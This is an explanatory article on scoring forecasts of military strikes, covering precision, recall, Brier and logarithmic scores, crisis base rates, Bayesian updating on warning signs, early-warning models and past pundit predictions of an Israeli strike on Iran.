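# How Well Commentators, Analysts and Forecasting Crowds Predict Military Strikes

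## What counts as predicting a military strike, and how is a prediction scored?

Predicting a military strike means saying in advance whether, and when, one state will attack another. Predictions come from columnists, television analysts, regional scholars, intelligence services, governments that issue public warnings, volunteers in forecasting tournaments, traders on prediction markets and, in the last few years, AI systems. Most are made during a crisis, a confrontation in which leaders see a serious threat, limited time to respond and a real chance of military hostilities. The onset of a strike is the first overt use of force by one state on another's territory in that crisis, such as an air raid, a missile attack or an invasion.

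Comparing such different forecasters requires a common scoring method. This is hard to design because strikes are rare even in crises, so someone who always predicts peace will usually be right. Much of what people say before a war is also too vague to mark right or wrong afterwards.

### Possible, eventual, imminent

People who warn of a strike may mean that one is possible, that one will happen at some point, or that one is imminent, meaning days away. Seven days is a reasonable test of "imminent", and it is the main test that *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) applied to Polymarket. Polymarket is a prediction market where a contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so its price can be read as a probability.

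A prediction that a strike will happen can be proved wrong only if it has an end date. Without one, a strike that is unlikely in any given year can become very likely over decades. If the chance of an attack between two hostile states stayed at 5% a year, the chance of at least one attack over fifty years would be 92%. The claim that a strike is possible implies almost nothing. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, his essay on the language of intelligence reports, compared it to saying that any of the ten horses in a race can win, including one with three legs.

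A prediction needs a numerical probability as well as an end date before anyone can score it. In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies called a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. No invasion came in 1951, but it is impossible to say whether the estimate was a good one, because its wording fits both a 20% and an 80% chance of invasion.

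Kent's remedy was a short table that tied phrases to numbers ("probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points). Many of his colleagues resisted, and there is a serious argument on their side: world politics is so murky that an analyst who writes 60% instead of 70% is only making a gut feeling look precise. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 888,328 numerical forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. Accuracy fell consistently when the forecasts were rounded to match the vocabularies that officials use: seven steps for the standard list of probability phrases, three for "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and two for verbs such as "we judge". The finer numbers therefore carried information, at least on questions precise enough for a judge to settle, which were the only kind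 in the data.

Vague words can also mislead decision-makers. Friedman and colleagues recount how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean good odds.

Public commentary is even looser. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock described how prominent pundits offer vivid scenarios without specifying the conditions, the time frame or the likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. Conditions matter because "if the talks fail, they will bomb" can be tested only if the talks fail. A vaguer statement, such as "Israel could well hit Iran if diplomacy runs out", is hard to prove wrong. If a strike comes, the speaker can claim to have predicted it, and if none comes, the speaker can say that it may still happen or that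 diplomacy may not have run out yet.

The event also needs a definition. After US forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas in January 2026, traders who had bet on a US invasion of Venezuela expected to be paid. Quartz reported that Polymarket refused because its contract covered only an offensive meant to establish control over Venezuelan territory, so the raid did not qualify. A forecast that anyone can score therefore needs an event that outsiders can recognise, a closing date and a probability.

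### A hundred crisis weeks

Suppose forecasters follow several tense confrontations for a total of 100 weeks, and in 4 of those weeks a strike follows within seven days. This proportion is realistic, since Fan and colleagues took 12,573 daily readings of Polymarket contracts on geopolitical events and found that the event occurred within a week of 3.9% of them. However, their events include ceasefires and summit talks as well as strikes.

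Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. If strikes happen in 4 of every 100 weeks, a forecaster who always predicts no strike is 96% accurate but misses every strike.

Now take an analyst who raises 10 alarms and catches 3 of the strikes. The analyst has 3 hits, 7 false alarms, 1 missed strike and 89 quiet weeks rightly left alone, which makes 92 correct calls. By accuracy this analyst is worse than the one who never warned anybody. Two other measures separate them:

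- **Precision** is the share of warnings that a strike followed within the stated window. Here it is 3 out of 10, or 30%.
- **Recall** is the share of the strikes for which there was a warning. Here it is 3 out of 4, or 75%. For "never" it is zero.

Precision and recall don't count weeks in which nobody warns and nothing happens, which makes them useful when strikes are rare. Adding 900 such weeks raises the accuracy of "never" to 99.6% and the analyst's to 99.2%, but leaves the analyst's precision and recall unchanged. Researchers who forecast armed conflict tend to prefer these measures for this sort of problem. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), for instance, uses the precision-recall curve as its main measure.

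Precision and recall are only meaningful together. If strikes occur in four of 100 weeks, an analyst who predicts one every week has perfect recall but 4% precision. An analyst who predicts a strike only once, in the most obvious week, may have perfect precision but 25% recall. Which analyst is more useful depends on the audience. An ambassador deciding whether to send families home may accept nine false alarms for every strike caught, but an airline that has to reroute hundreds of flights each time may not.

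Lead time, the interval between a warning and the strike, also complicates scoring. If the analyst's three correct alarms came one, three and six days ahead, the median lead was three days, enough to close an airport but perhaps not to empty a city. Longer leads are better, other things equal, but a commentator can get one simply by repeating the same warning. Someone who says at the start of each week of a ten-week crisis that an attack is days away, and is right only in the tenth, has a lead of more than nine weeks counted from the first warning, but a precision of 10%. A lead time is therefore nearly worthless without the precision, and a warning that comes too early must count as a false alarm for the week it named, even if a strike comes later.

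### Scoring probabilities

Forecasts given as probabilities can be scored more finely than yes-or-no forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual scores. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. On the Yugoslav question of 1951, two board members signed the same sentence, one with 20% in mind and the other with 80%. The outcome was 0, so the first would have scored 0.2² = 0.04 and the second 0.8² = 0.64.

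The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who gave that outcome 100% scores zero, and lower probabilities give more negative scores. The score has no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores negative infinity.

Suppose the analyst gives a 1% chance of a strike to each of the 90 weeks without an alarm. The scores below compare two possible probabilities for the 10 weeks with an alarm against two other forecasters. One always says "never", and the other knows only that strikes follow 4% of crisis weeks and gives 4% every time.

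| Forecaster | Probabilities | Brier score | Logarithmic score (natural logs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never" | 0% every week | 0.040 | infinitely bad |
| Base rate only | 4% every week | 0.038 | −0.168 |
| Bold analyst | 60% on alarms, 1% otherwise | 0.040 | −0.134 |
| Measured analyst | 30% on alarms, 1% otherwise | 0.031 | −0.116 |

The bold analyst raised ten alarms, each giving a 60% chance of a strike. Strikes followed three of them, and the analyst missed one other strike. This earned the same Brier score as always saying 0%. Because strikes followed 30% of the alarms, an alarm with probability p has an average squared error of 0.21 + (p − 0.3)². Forecasts of 60% and 0% are both 30 points away from 30%, so their average errors are equal. The 0.21 remains whatever p is, because the same p applies to the three alarms that were followed by strikes and the seven that weren't.

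The measured analyst is well calibrated: events given 30% happened 30% of the time, and of the 90 weeks given 1%, one was followed by a strike. The bold analyst is overconfident. But good calibration doesn't require telling risky weeks from quiet ones. The forecaster who says 4% every week is also perfectly calibrated. Paleka and colleagues make the same point with a papal conclave, where giving each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict the next pope.

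Ten alarms are also a very small sample. If an analyst gave each alarm a 60% chance and was right 60% of the time in the long run, three or fewer of any ten alarms would be correct about one time in twenty. Most people who comment on wars have a record of fewer than ten alarms, and a single famous call, right or wrong, is very weak evidence of how well calibrated someone is.

The choice of score can change the ranking. The forecaster who always says 4% narrowly beats the bold analyst on the Brier score but clearly loses on the logarithmic score, which penalizes a 4% forecast for a strike that happens much more than a 60% forecast for one that doesn't. Both rules are strictly proper, meaning forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Accuracy lacks that property, and Paleka and colleagues advise against using it as the main measure on yes-or-no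 questions.

Brier scores are also comparable only when they cover the same questions over the same dates, because the expected score depends on how often the event happens. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate b, the frequency of the event in comparable situations, has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.0384 for an event with a 4% chance. A score of 0.05 would therefore be excellent on close elections, but on crisis weeks with a 4% chance of a strike it would be worse than always forecasting no strike.

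Converting probabilities back into warnings can mislead. A common convention, which Fan and colleagues use for part of their study, treats a probability of 50% or more as a warning. By that rule the measured analyst, who never goes above 30%, issued no warnings in 100 weeks and has a recall of zero, although no one in the table has a better score. A fairer comparison, which Fan and colleagues also make, sets each forecaster's threshold so that all of them catch the same share of strikes, say half, and then compares how often their warnings were right.

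### From ten months to one week

Forecasters rarely state the time window that a listener cares about. On 21 February 2026, the price of a Polymarket contract implied a 75% chance that the United States would strike Iran by 31 December. That window was 313 days long, so the 75% did not necessarily mean that a strike was likely soon.

To turn it into a weekly figure, start from the chance of no strike, which is 25% over the whole period. If the risk is the same every day, the chance of getting through any seven days without a strike is 0.25 raised to the power 7/313, or about 0.97. The chance of a strike in any one week, provided that none has come before it, is therefore about 3%. For any probability P over D days:

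weekly probability = 1 − (1 − P)^(7/D)

If a forecast gives a 75% chance of a strike by the end of December, roughly 45 weeks away, dividing 75 by 45 gives a weekly risk of 1.7%, which is too low. A risk of 1.7% a week adds up to only about 53% over that period, because the first strike can happen in a given week only if there was none in the earlier weeks. A weekly risk of 3%, which most people would dismiss, comes to about 80% if it lasts a year.

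A forecaster can use the same formula to update a prediction as time passes without a strike. If half of the window has passed and the daily risk has not changed, a 75% forecast should fall to 50%. A commentator who said 75% in February and still says 75% in late July, for the same 31 December deadline, has in effect roughly doubled their estimate of the daily risk.

The even spread is an assumption, and in a real crisis usually a poor one. Risk bunches around ultimatums, the arrival of aircraft carriers and the collapse of talks. The Polymarket traders did not spread theirs evenly: on the same day they put the chance of a strike by 28 February at 20%, nearly seven times the even-spread figure. Contracts on one question with successive closing dates form a deadline ladder, and Fan and colleagues use such ladders to split a forecast into two parts:

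chance by a given date = chance by the last date × chance by the given date, if it happens at all

If a forecaster gives a 0.75 probability of a strike within the year and a 0.20 probability of one by an earlier deadline, the implied probability that a strike within the year would come by the earlier deadline is 0.27 (0.20 ≈ 0.75 × 0.27). A forecaster can be good at judging whether a strike will come and poor at judging how soon, or the reverse, and a single probability for a distant deadline shows almost nothing about how well they judge timing.

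### The attacks in question

People arguing about who can predict a strike often cite the same six attacks. Because all six happened, they can help measure recall but not precision. Measuring precision also requires crises in which people expected an attack and none came.

| Date | Attacker and target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2014 | Russia, Ukraine | Armed men stormed government buildings in Crimea; Russia annexed the peninsula on 18 March. |
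| 24 February 2022 | Russia, Ukraine | Russia launched a full invasion by land, with missile and air strikes across the country. |
| 7 May 2025 | India, Pakistan | India struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir; the two sides fought until 10 May. |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel, then the US, against Iran | Israel attacked nuclear and military sites, and the US bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. |
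| 3 January 2026 | US, Venezuela | US forces struck targets across the country and captured President Maduro. |
| 28 February 2026 | US and Israel, Iran | Coordinated attacks hit military, naval and nuclear sites and killed many senior leaders. |

The June 2025 fighting, which *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* (Ewers and Tabatabai, 2026) calls the Twelve-Day War, had two onsets nine days apart, one by Israel and one by the United States, so forecasts about the two countries are treated separately. The attacks of February 2026 also count separately because they belong to a new crisis. *Three Perspectives on What Is Happening in Iran* (Freeman Spogli Institute, 2026) describes their targets.

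Two of the dates are open to argument, including the one for Crimea. The attackers there wore no insignia and Moscow at first denied that they were its soldiers, so the use of force was hardly overt. The date rests on a later finding by the European Court of Human Rights that Russia had effective control of the peninsula from 27 February 2014, as reported in the Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Ukraine v. Russia case* (2021).

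The start of the US strikes on Venezuela is harder to date. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro* (2026) dates the strikes across the country to 3 January, but it also lists an earlier drone strike on a port facility. A government official told The Intercept (2025) that the CIA had carried out that strike on 24 December, against a dock that US officials linked to a Venezuelan gang, and that nobody died. Tamsut (2025), in *Trump says US hit Venezuela drug boat loading facility*, reported President Trump's public confirmation on 30 December. It seems better to date the onset to 3 January and treat the dock strike as a covert operation that came before the open attack. A forecaster who had given a high probability to a US strike on Venezuelan soil before the new year would then be wrong, but would be right if the dock strike counted.

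## How often do crises between states turn violent?

The forecaster who gave every crisis week a 4% chance of a strike narrowly beat the bold analyst on the Brier score without knowing anything about the individual crises. The 4% was a base rate, which depends on the reference class, the set of past situations treated as comparable. For military strikes, a forecaster's starting estimate can range from well below 1% to more than 60%, depending on the reference class chosen.

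### Any two countries in any year

*Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) lists every pair of countries for each year since the Second World War. Of the 303,814 entries, 1,042 (0.34%) were pairs at war. Some of those wars had begun in an earlier year, so the chance that a pair starts a war in a given year is even lower.

Conflicts between states have become more common lately. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted two in 2023 and eight in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946 (*UCDP*, 2026). But the world's 195 or so states form about 19,000 pairs, so even in 2025 only about one pair in 2,400 was in conflict.

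These rates are almost useless once troops are moving. Most pairs of countries have no dispute, no mobilized forces and no urgent decision to make, as Rao (2026) argues in *Revenge of the Experts*. An analyst who starts from the rate for all pairs will find nearly every warning of war absurd, including the correct ones.

Including pairs of states with little risk of war also makes the causes of war harder to see. Beck, King and Zeng conjectured in *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict* that these causes have tiny effects on most pairs but large and stable effects where the risk was already high. A new missile or a change of government may matter a great deal between India and Pakistan and not at all between Burkina Faso and St Lucia, so the average effect across all pairs would be close to zero.

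Researchers often study only "politically relevant" pairs of states, meaning neighbours or pairs that include a major power. King and Zeng call this reasonable but point out that it changes the question. The filter would also exclude Israel and Iran, which went to war in June 2025, because they share no border and neither is usually counted as a major power.

### Once a crisis has begun

A better reference class is confrontations that had already become dangerous. The International Crisis Behavior project lists only those in which leaders saw a threat, time pressure and a real chance of fighting, which leaves out most hostile speeches and border incidents. Version 16 of the list contains 512 crises between 1918 and 2021.

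Rao reports how the crises since 1945 ended. Roughly one in four passed without violence, about one in three saw nothing worse than minor clashes, one in four brought serious clashes, and 17% became full-scale wars. About 42% therefore ended in serious clashes or war. The share varies widely with how the crisis opened and what leaders thought was at stake:

| Crises since 1945 | Share that reached serious clashes or full-scale war |
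|---|---|
| Opened with a violent act | 61% |
| Opened with a non-violent military move, such as a mobilization | 19% |
| Opened with a verbal, political or economic act | 23% |
| Leaders saw the threat as existential | 69% |
| Leaders saw lower stakes | 37% |

The 61% is little help in predicting a first strike, because in many of those crises the first strike had already happened. The figures for crises that opened without violence are more useful, and they are close to one in five. The overall 42% is too high a starting point when nobody has yet fired, because it also includes crises that opened with violence. Those must make up roughly half of all crises if they escalated 61% of the time and the others about 21%.

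The one-in-five figure may also be too low because it counts only serious clashes and wars. A single air raid that kills a few people is a strike too, but it could well be classed as a minor clash, the category in which a third of all crises ended. The chance of some strike in a crisis that opened peacefully is therefore probably above 20%, though Rao's figures can't be used to work out by how much.

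The figures for stakes are harder to use. Researchers judge what leaders perceived from records and memoirs, often long afterwards, when they know whether war came. Forecasters have to guess during the crisis, when leaders have good reason to exaggerate the stakes. They also can't simply combine the 69% with the rate for a given opening, because existential crises may often be the ones that open with violence. Rao notes that nearly a third of existential crises still end without serious fighting, because the states settle or drop the matter.

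The definition of a crisis also matters. The project's site hosts separate datasets of "near crises" and of one-sided crises, in which one government believed it was in a crisis and its adversary did not. Hewitt and Wilkenfeld found 109 one-sided crises between 1918 and 1994, and found that states behaved differently in them. A commentator who calls every angry exchange a crisis is describing a larger and probably calmer set of cases, and shouldn't apply rates from the strict list to it.

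All these rates cover a whole crisis, however long it lasts. If a crisis has a 20% chance of escalating over ten weeks, and the risk is constant, the chance in any one week is about 2%. A forecaster can therefore expect one in five such crises to escalate and still be right, in most weeks, to doubt that an attack is imminent.

### Why mobilization is a weak sign

Crises that opened with a mobilization or a show of force escalated four percentage points less often than crises that opened with words or sanctions, a gap too small to mean much in a few hundred crises at most. But there is no sign that moving troops makes war more likely than making threats does, which is surprising given how much attention satellite pictures of tanks receive.

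One reason is that governments move forces for many purposes other than attack, such as deterring an enemy, reassuring an ally or adding weight to a demand. A government that mobilizes openly is often hoping to get its way without fighting. Another reason is selection, because a government that has decided to attack has an interest in hiding its preparations. If it hides them successfully, its crisis enters the data as one that opened with violence, so the mobilization row disproportionately contains crises in which a government wanted its troops to be seen.

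The standard categories for military acts also separate mobilization from attack. *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) classes mobilization as a "display of force", along with alerts and border fortification, and an attack as a "use of force". The codebook warns against treating the categories as steps on a scale, so a mobilization isn't necessarily one step short of war.

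Rao nevertheless lists troop movements among the actions that a "cheap announcement" cannot fake. The two points are compatible. A mobilization costs money and disrupts lives, so it shows that a government takes the dispute seriously, but the government may still hope never to carry out its threat. The 19% also applies only to crises that began with a military move. Rao's figures do not cover a build-up in the eighth week, after talks have failed and a deadline has passed, which may be a much stronger sign of violence to come.

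### What the datasets count

The main alternative to the crisis list, the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, is based on what states did rather than what leaders perceived. It covers 1816 to 2014 and includes every case in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, short of war. The rate also depends on whether researchers count disputes or pairs of states. The project recorded about 300 disputes from 1993 to 2001 but more than 500 opposing pairs of states, because some disputes had many participants.

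Gibler and Miller's Militarized Interstate Events data split disputes into separate daily events. Our World in Data's *States involved in interstate conflicts* (2023) uses these data and counts a state as involved in conflict in any year when force was threatened, displayed or used. One long crisis can include dozens of events, so the share of events that are attacks isn't the same as the share of crises that lead to an attack.

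Lists of wars are much shorter. Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* describes Correlates of War data on 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003. *Forecast Factors*, a guide for forecasters by a user of the forecasting site Metaculus, lists 60 since the Second World War. It counts a conflict as a war only if at least one country loses 0.01% of its population in combat against another country's military within ten years. A country of 30 million would have to lose 3,000 soldiers, so a raid like the one that captured Maduro would not qualify. The author seems to have applied the rule loosely, since the list includes the 1994 US landing in Haiti, which met almost no resistance.

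The dispute list is the best known of these datasets and the most contested. Gibler, Miller and Little spent five years trying to trace every case to the historical record for *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001*. They recommended dropping 251 cases, more than a tenth of the total, because they found no military incident or the dispute was already listed under another entry. They linked another 75 to other cases and could not find 19.

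In *Updating the Militarized Interstate Dispute Data*, Palmer, D'Orazio and colleagues (2020), the team behind the list, accepted about 76% of the recommended drops and merges. When they reran published studies on the corrected data, few conclusions changed, and those that did changed only modestly. Miller, Gibler and Little (2021) replied in *The Importance of Correct Measurement* that these reruns contained substantial errors and that the team had still not examined more than ten thousand other values the critics had changed. Gibler and Miller then published their own dataset, and in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Dataset, 1816-2014* (2024) they report correcting thousands of errors and adding 108 conflicts.

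The deletions have little effect on base rates. If 20% of the listed disputes turned violent and a tenth of the list were spurious, removing the spurious cases would raise the rate only to about 22%, even if all of them were peaceful. That change is small compared with the gap between 19% and 61%.

Another disagreement, over which disputes belong on the list, matters more to anyone studying first strikes. Gibler and Little, in *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816-2001*, showed that many disputes are listed only because a government protested at the treatment of its private citizens, such as fishermen whose boats another state had seized. These disputes have different causes from confrontations between armies, and including them biases the results.

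The other disagreement is about who started the fighting. Gibler and Miller code an "attack" when one side clearly began it and a "clash" when nobody can tell. They say the managers of the older list did not know of this original distinction. If so, the older data are least reliable on who struck first, which a strike forecaster needs to know.

### Updating on a signal

A base rate is a starting point that forecasters have to adjust for the particular case. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment for any warning sign, based on how often the sign appears before an attack and how often it appears when no attack follows.

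About 19% of crises that a state opens by moving forces would escalate. If the United States then ordered staff to leave its embassy in the threatened country, the chance of escalation would be about 54%, assuming that such orders precede half of the crises that escalate and also occur in a tenth of those that do not. Of 1,000 crises opened this way, about 190 would escalate, and 95 of those would have had an order. So would 81 of the 810 that did not escalate, which means 95 of the 176 crises with an order would escalate.

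The same calculation is quicker with odds. The sign occurs in 50% of crises that escalate and 10% of those that don't, so it multiplies the odds of escalation by five, from 19:81 to 95:81. If a second sign, a surge of the tanker aircraft that refuel bombers in flight, occurs in 60% of crises that escalate and 20% of those that don't, it multiplies the odds by three. The table applies both multipliers to different reference classes, treating serious escalation as a stand-in for a strike.

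| Reference class | Starting chance | After the embassy order | After the tanker surge too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair of countries, any year | 0.34% | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| One week of a crisis | 4% | 17% | 38% |
| Crises opened by a non-violent military move | 19% | 54% | 78% |
| All crises since 1945 | 42% | 78% | 92% |
| Crises opened by a violent act | 61% | 89% | 96% |

Two analysts who agree completely about the signs can therefore put the chance of a strike at different levels, one at 17% and the other at 78%. Part of the gap is justified, because the 17% is for the coming week and the 78% is for the whole crisis.

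The first row is wrong for a different reason, because the fivefold ratio came from assumptions about crises. Embassies almost never evacuate for fear of war when countries are at peace, so an evacuation then would be far stronger evidence. The crisis itself is also evidence. It raises the odds of war about sixtyfold, from the 0.34% of pairs at war to the 17% of crises that end in full-scale war. An analyst who starts from all pairs and leaves out that increase will greatly underestimate the risk, while starting from the crisis rate and then raising the estimate because tension is high counts the crisis twice.

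The figures in the last column are upper limits, because multiplying by five and then by three is correct only if the two signs are independent given the outcome, and they seldom are. A government that sends tankers to frighten an opponent will often also evacuate its embassies in case the opponent reacts, so the second sign may add little to the first.

The likelihoods are the weakest part of the example, and evidence about embassies narrows them only a little. In *State Department* (2007), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, counted more than 270 evacuations of US diplomatic posts since 1988. The reasons included civil strife, terrorism, natural disasters, disease and threats of war. GAO later counted 23 posts evacuated between October 2012 and September 2016. Most evacuations do not precede an attack by a foreign state. Closing a post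 is rarer. The department's inspector general (State Department OIG 2024) listed only seven posts evacuated and closed since 2014, including Kyiv in February 2022 and Kabul in August 2021, when the Taliban took the city.

None of these counts covers only evacuations during crises between states, which is the number required for the calculation. If embassies were ordered to evacuate in 30% of the crises that end peacefully instead of 10%, the 54% would fall to 28%.

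Embassy departure requests can also come too late to help forecasters predict an attack. On 1 March 2026, the day after the attack on Iran began, the US embassies in Qatar and Kuwait asked for permission to let staff leave, according to AP. They were responding to the risk of Iranian retaliation against those countries.

### Seventy years without an invasion of Taiwan

Sometimes there is no good set of similar crises, and the only base rate comes from the two sides' own history. Six anonymous superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in the Good Judgment forecasting tournaments, told the magazine UnHerd how they had estimated the chance that a China–Taiwan conflict would kill at least 100 people before 2026, about five years ahead. One of them started from the fact that China has not invaded Taiwan since the nationalist government fled there in 1949. If the chance of an invasion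 were 50% in every five-year period, the chance of 70 years, or fourteen periods, without one would be 0.5^14, about one in 16,000. The forecaster concluded that the chance for the next five years must be below 50%.

The forecasters then raised their estimates because of China's growing military strength, its harsher language and Taiwan's poor defences, and lowered them because an attempt would be enormously risky for any Chinese leader, who could also leave it to a successor. Their final estimates ranged from 8% to 23%, with a median of 14%.

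The argument is sound, but it rules out little beyond a constant 50% chance per five years. A constant 10% chance would produce fourteen peaceful periods 23% of the time, and a constant 5% chance would do so about half the time, so the record is compatible with both. Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule of thumb for events that have never happened, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives an estimate of 1/16, or about 6%, per five years.

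The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. China had no means of invading Taiwan in 1960, so the chance of an invasion then is a poor guide to the chance today. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 after about a century and a half of mostly mild protest. In 1981, the same arithmetic would have correctly given odds of about a billion to one against a constant 50% risk per five years, but it would not have helped anyone predict the invasion the next year.

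Another problem is that the argument counts only invasions of the main island, while the forecast covered any conflict with at least 100 deaths. Chinese and nationalist forces fought battles that deadly over smaller islands in the early and mid-1950s, so two of the fourteen periods, or 14%, contained such a conflict. That figure matches the median by coincidence. Since both periods ended before 1960, a forecaster still has to decide how much such old fighting should count.

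Of the 60 wars listed in *Forecast Factors*, 27 belonged to a series between the same two opponents, and none of those 27 came after more than 25 years of peace between them. *Forecast Factors* then lowered its estimate of the chance of a full-scale Chinese invasion of Taiwan to 2% by 2025, 9% by 2030 and 15% by 2035, partly because the two sides had not fought since the 1950s. But the other 33 wars were not repeats, so a long peace is far from a guarantee against war.

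No such conflict occurred before 2026. This doesn't show whether the superforecasters' 14% forecast was accurate, since events given that probability should fail to happen about six times out of seven. On the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, the crowd put the chance of a lethal clash between Taiwanese and Chinese forces before October 2025 at 1% just before the question closed.

### Statistical early-warning models

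Forecasters can also take a more systematic approach, using models that estimate the risk of violence worldwide. One of the best known is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University. According to PRIO's *VIEWS* project page, it forecasts deaths in conflicts involving at least one government, one to 36 months ahead. It makes these forecasts for countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares 55 kilometres wide. Its inputs include past violence, economic conditions, climate and political institutions.

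According to PRIO (2025), the model correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. That is useful to an aid agency deciding where to send supplies, but copying the previous year's ranking would probably also do well, because wars tend to continue. The forecast for 2026 put Ukraine first, with 28,300 expected battle deaths, followed by Palestine/Israel and Sudan. Iran, which was attacked in February 2026, was not in the top ten.

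New wars are much harder to predict than continuing ones. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) uses monthly data on battle deaths in countries around the world. Right after a conflict stops, the chance that killing resumes is close to 40%. The monthly risk is about 0.5% after two years of peace and about 0.2% after ten. Almost 90% of all outbreaks come within two years of the last one. A model based only on which countries have recently been at war will therefore catch most outbreaks, but governments will learn little from it. Mueller and Rauh call predicting an outbreak after a long peace the hard problem.

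An algorithm sorted more than four million newspaper articles into topics. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then used each country's news topics and conflict history to estimate its risk of conflict. The trees used conflict history first and news topics mainly for countries with no recent violence. In those countries, a fall in coverage of subjects such as business and trade helped predict conflict. Using both sources, the model forecast some of the hard cases. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes a public version of the system that is updated every month.

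Most of this work is about civil war. Mueller and Rauh focus on it, and their data on deaths within a country do not separate a foreign air raid from a rebellion. VIEWS forecasts "state-based" violence, which includes fighting both within and between states, according to the UN commission ESCWA, which publishes a version of the model. But most of the examples are civil conflicts. The Uppsala program counted 65 conflicts involving a state in 2025, and only eight were between states, even in that record year, so a model trained on all of them is fitted mainly to civil wars.

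Wars between states may also show fewer warning signs. *Forecast Factors* notes that people generally consider them harder to predict because a few leaders make the decision. These models would be poor at predicting an imminent strike in any case, because most of their forecasts cover a month or more, and a leader can order an air raid and have it carried out between monthly updates.

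## How have commentators' confident predictions turned out?

Commentators try to predict the year, the week or even the evening of a particular attack, which the monthly models can't do. Iran has been their most regular subject. When the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman announced in January 2012 that Israel would strike Iran that year, the Los Angeles Times' *Will Israel attack Iran?* (2012) responded by listing 14 earlier headlines on the same theme, going back to August 2004. Ten of the 14 were questions, which no outcome can prove wrong, including one from The Week in August 2010 about whether Israel would attack in the next three days.

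Other writers made firmer predictions. When Bergman's forecast came out, Foreign Policy's *What’s new in the latest speculation over Israel attacking Iran* recalled several of these, as did Gary Sick, who had handled Iran at the White House during the 1979 revolution. In *Will Israel Really Attack Iran?* (2012), Sick called such predictions almost "an annual ritual".

| Who | When | Claim | Window | Result |
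|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seymour Hersh, investigative reporter | April 2006 | The US was planning for a "possible major air attack" | None | Nothing to score |
| John Bolton, former US ambassador to the UN | About 2008 | The US or Israel would strike | Before President Bush left office in January 2009 | No attack |
| Benny Morris, Israeli historian | July 2008 | Israel would "almost surely" attack nuclear sites | Four to seven months | No attack |
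| Micah Zenko, US security scholar | August 2009 | If diplomacy failed, the world should be prepared for an Israeli attack | Iran's answer was due in late September; no end date for the attack | No attack followed |
| Jeffrey Goldberg, The Atlantic | August 2010 | "Better than 50 percent chance" of an Israeli strike | By July 2011 | No attack |
| Ronen Bergman, Yedioth Ahronoth | January 2012 | Israel "will indeed strike" | 2012 | No attack |
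| Gary Sick | January 2012 | Israel would not attack | 2012, by implication | Correct |

Two of these can't be scored. Hersh's *The Iran Plans* (2006) described target lists, US combat teams inside Iran and a debate over nuclear bunker-busters, but gave no date or probability. One military planner told Hersh that the preparations were a campaign of "coercion", so the article left open the possibility of a bluff. Zenko's *Israel has Iran in its sights*, in the Los Angeles Times, set a deadline for Iran's answer but none for an Israeli attack. Iran kept enriching uranium after September 2009 and Israel did not attack, but the article's "be prepared" is advice, which can't be false.

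### Early or wrong?

Most of these forecasters predicted a date as well as an attack, so Israel's attack in June 2025 does not make their predictions correct. Bergman predicted an attack in 2012, and anyone who postponed a trip or an investment because of his article would have waited more than 12 years for it. Someone who predicted an Israeli attack at the start of every year from 2006 to 2025 would have been right once in 20 years, or twice if one counts 2024, when Israel openly bombed Iranian air defences and missile plants in reply to an Iranian missile attack.

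A better defence is that Israel nearly attacked in the period Goldberg and Bergman named. Ehud Barak, then defence minister, later said in recordings described in Ynet's *Barak* that he and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had pushed for an attack between 2010 and 2012 and that colleagues had blocked it three times. In 2010 the head of the armed forces would not tell them the military was capable of it. A year later his successor said it was, but two ministers, Moshe Ya'alon and Yuval Steinitz, backed away when they heard about the risks.

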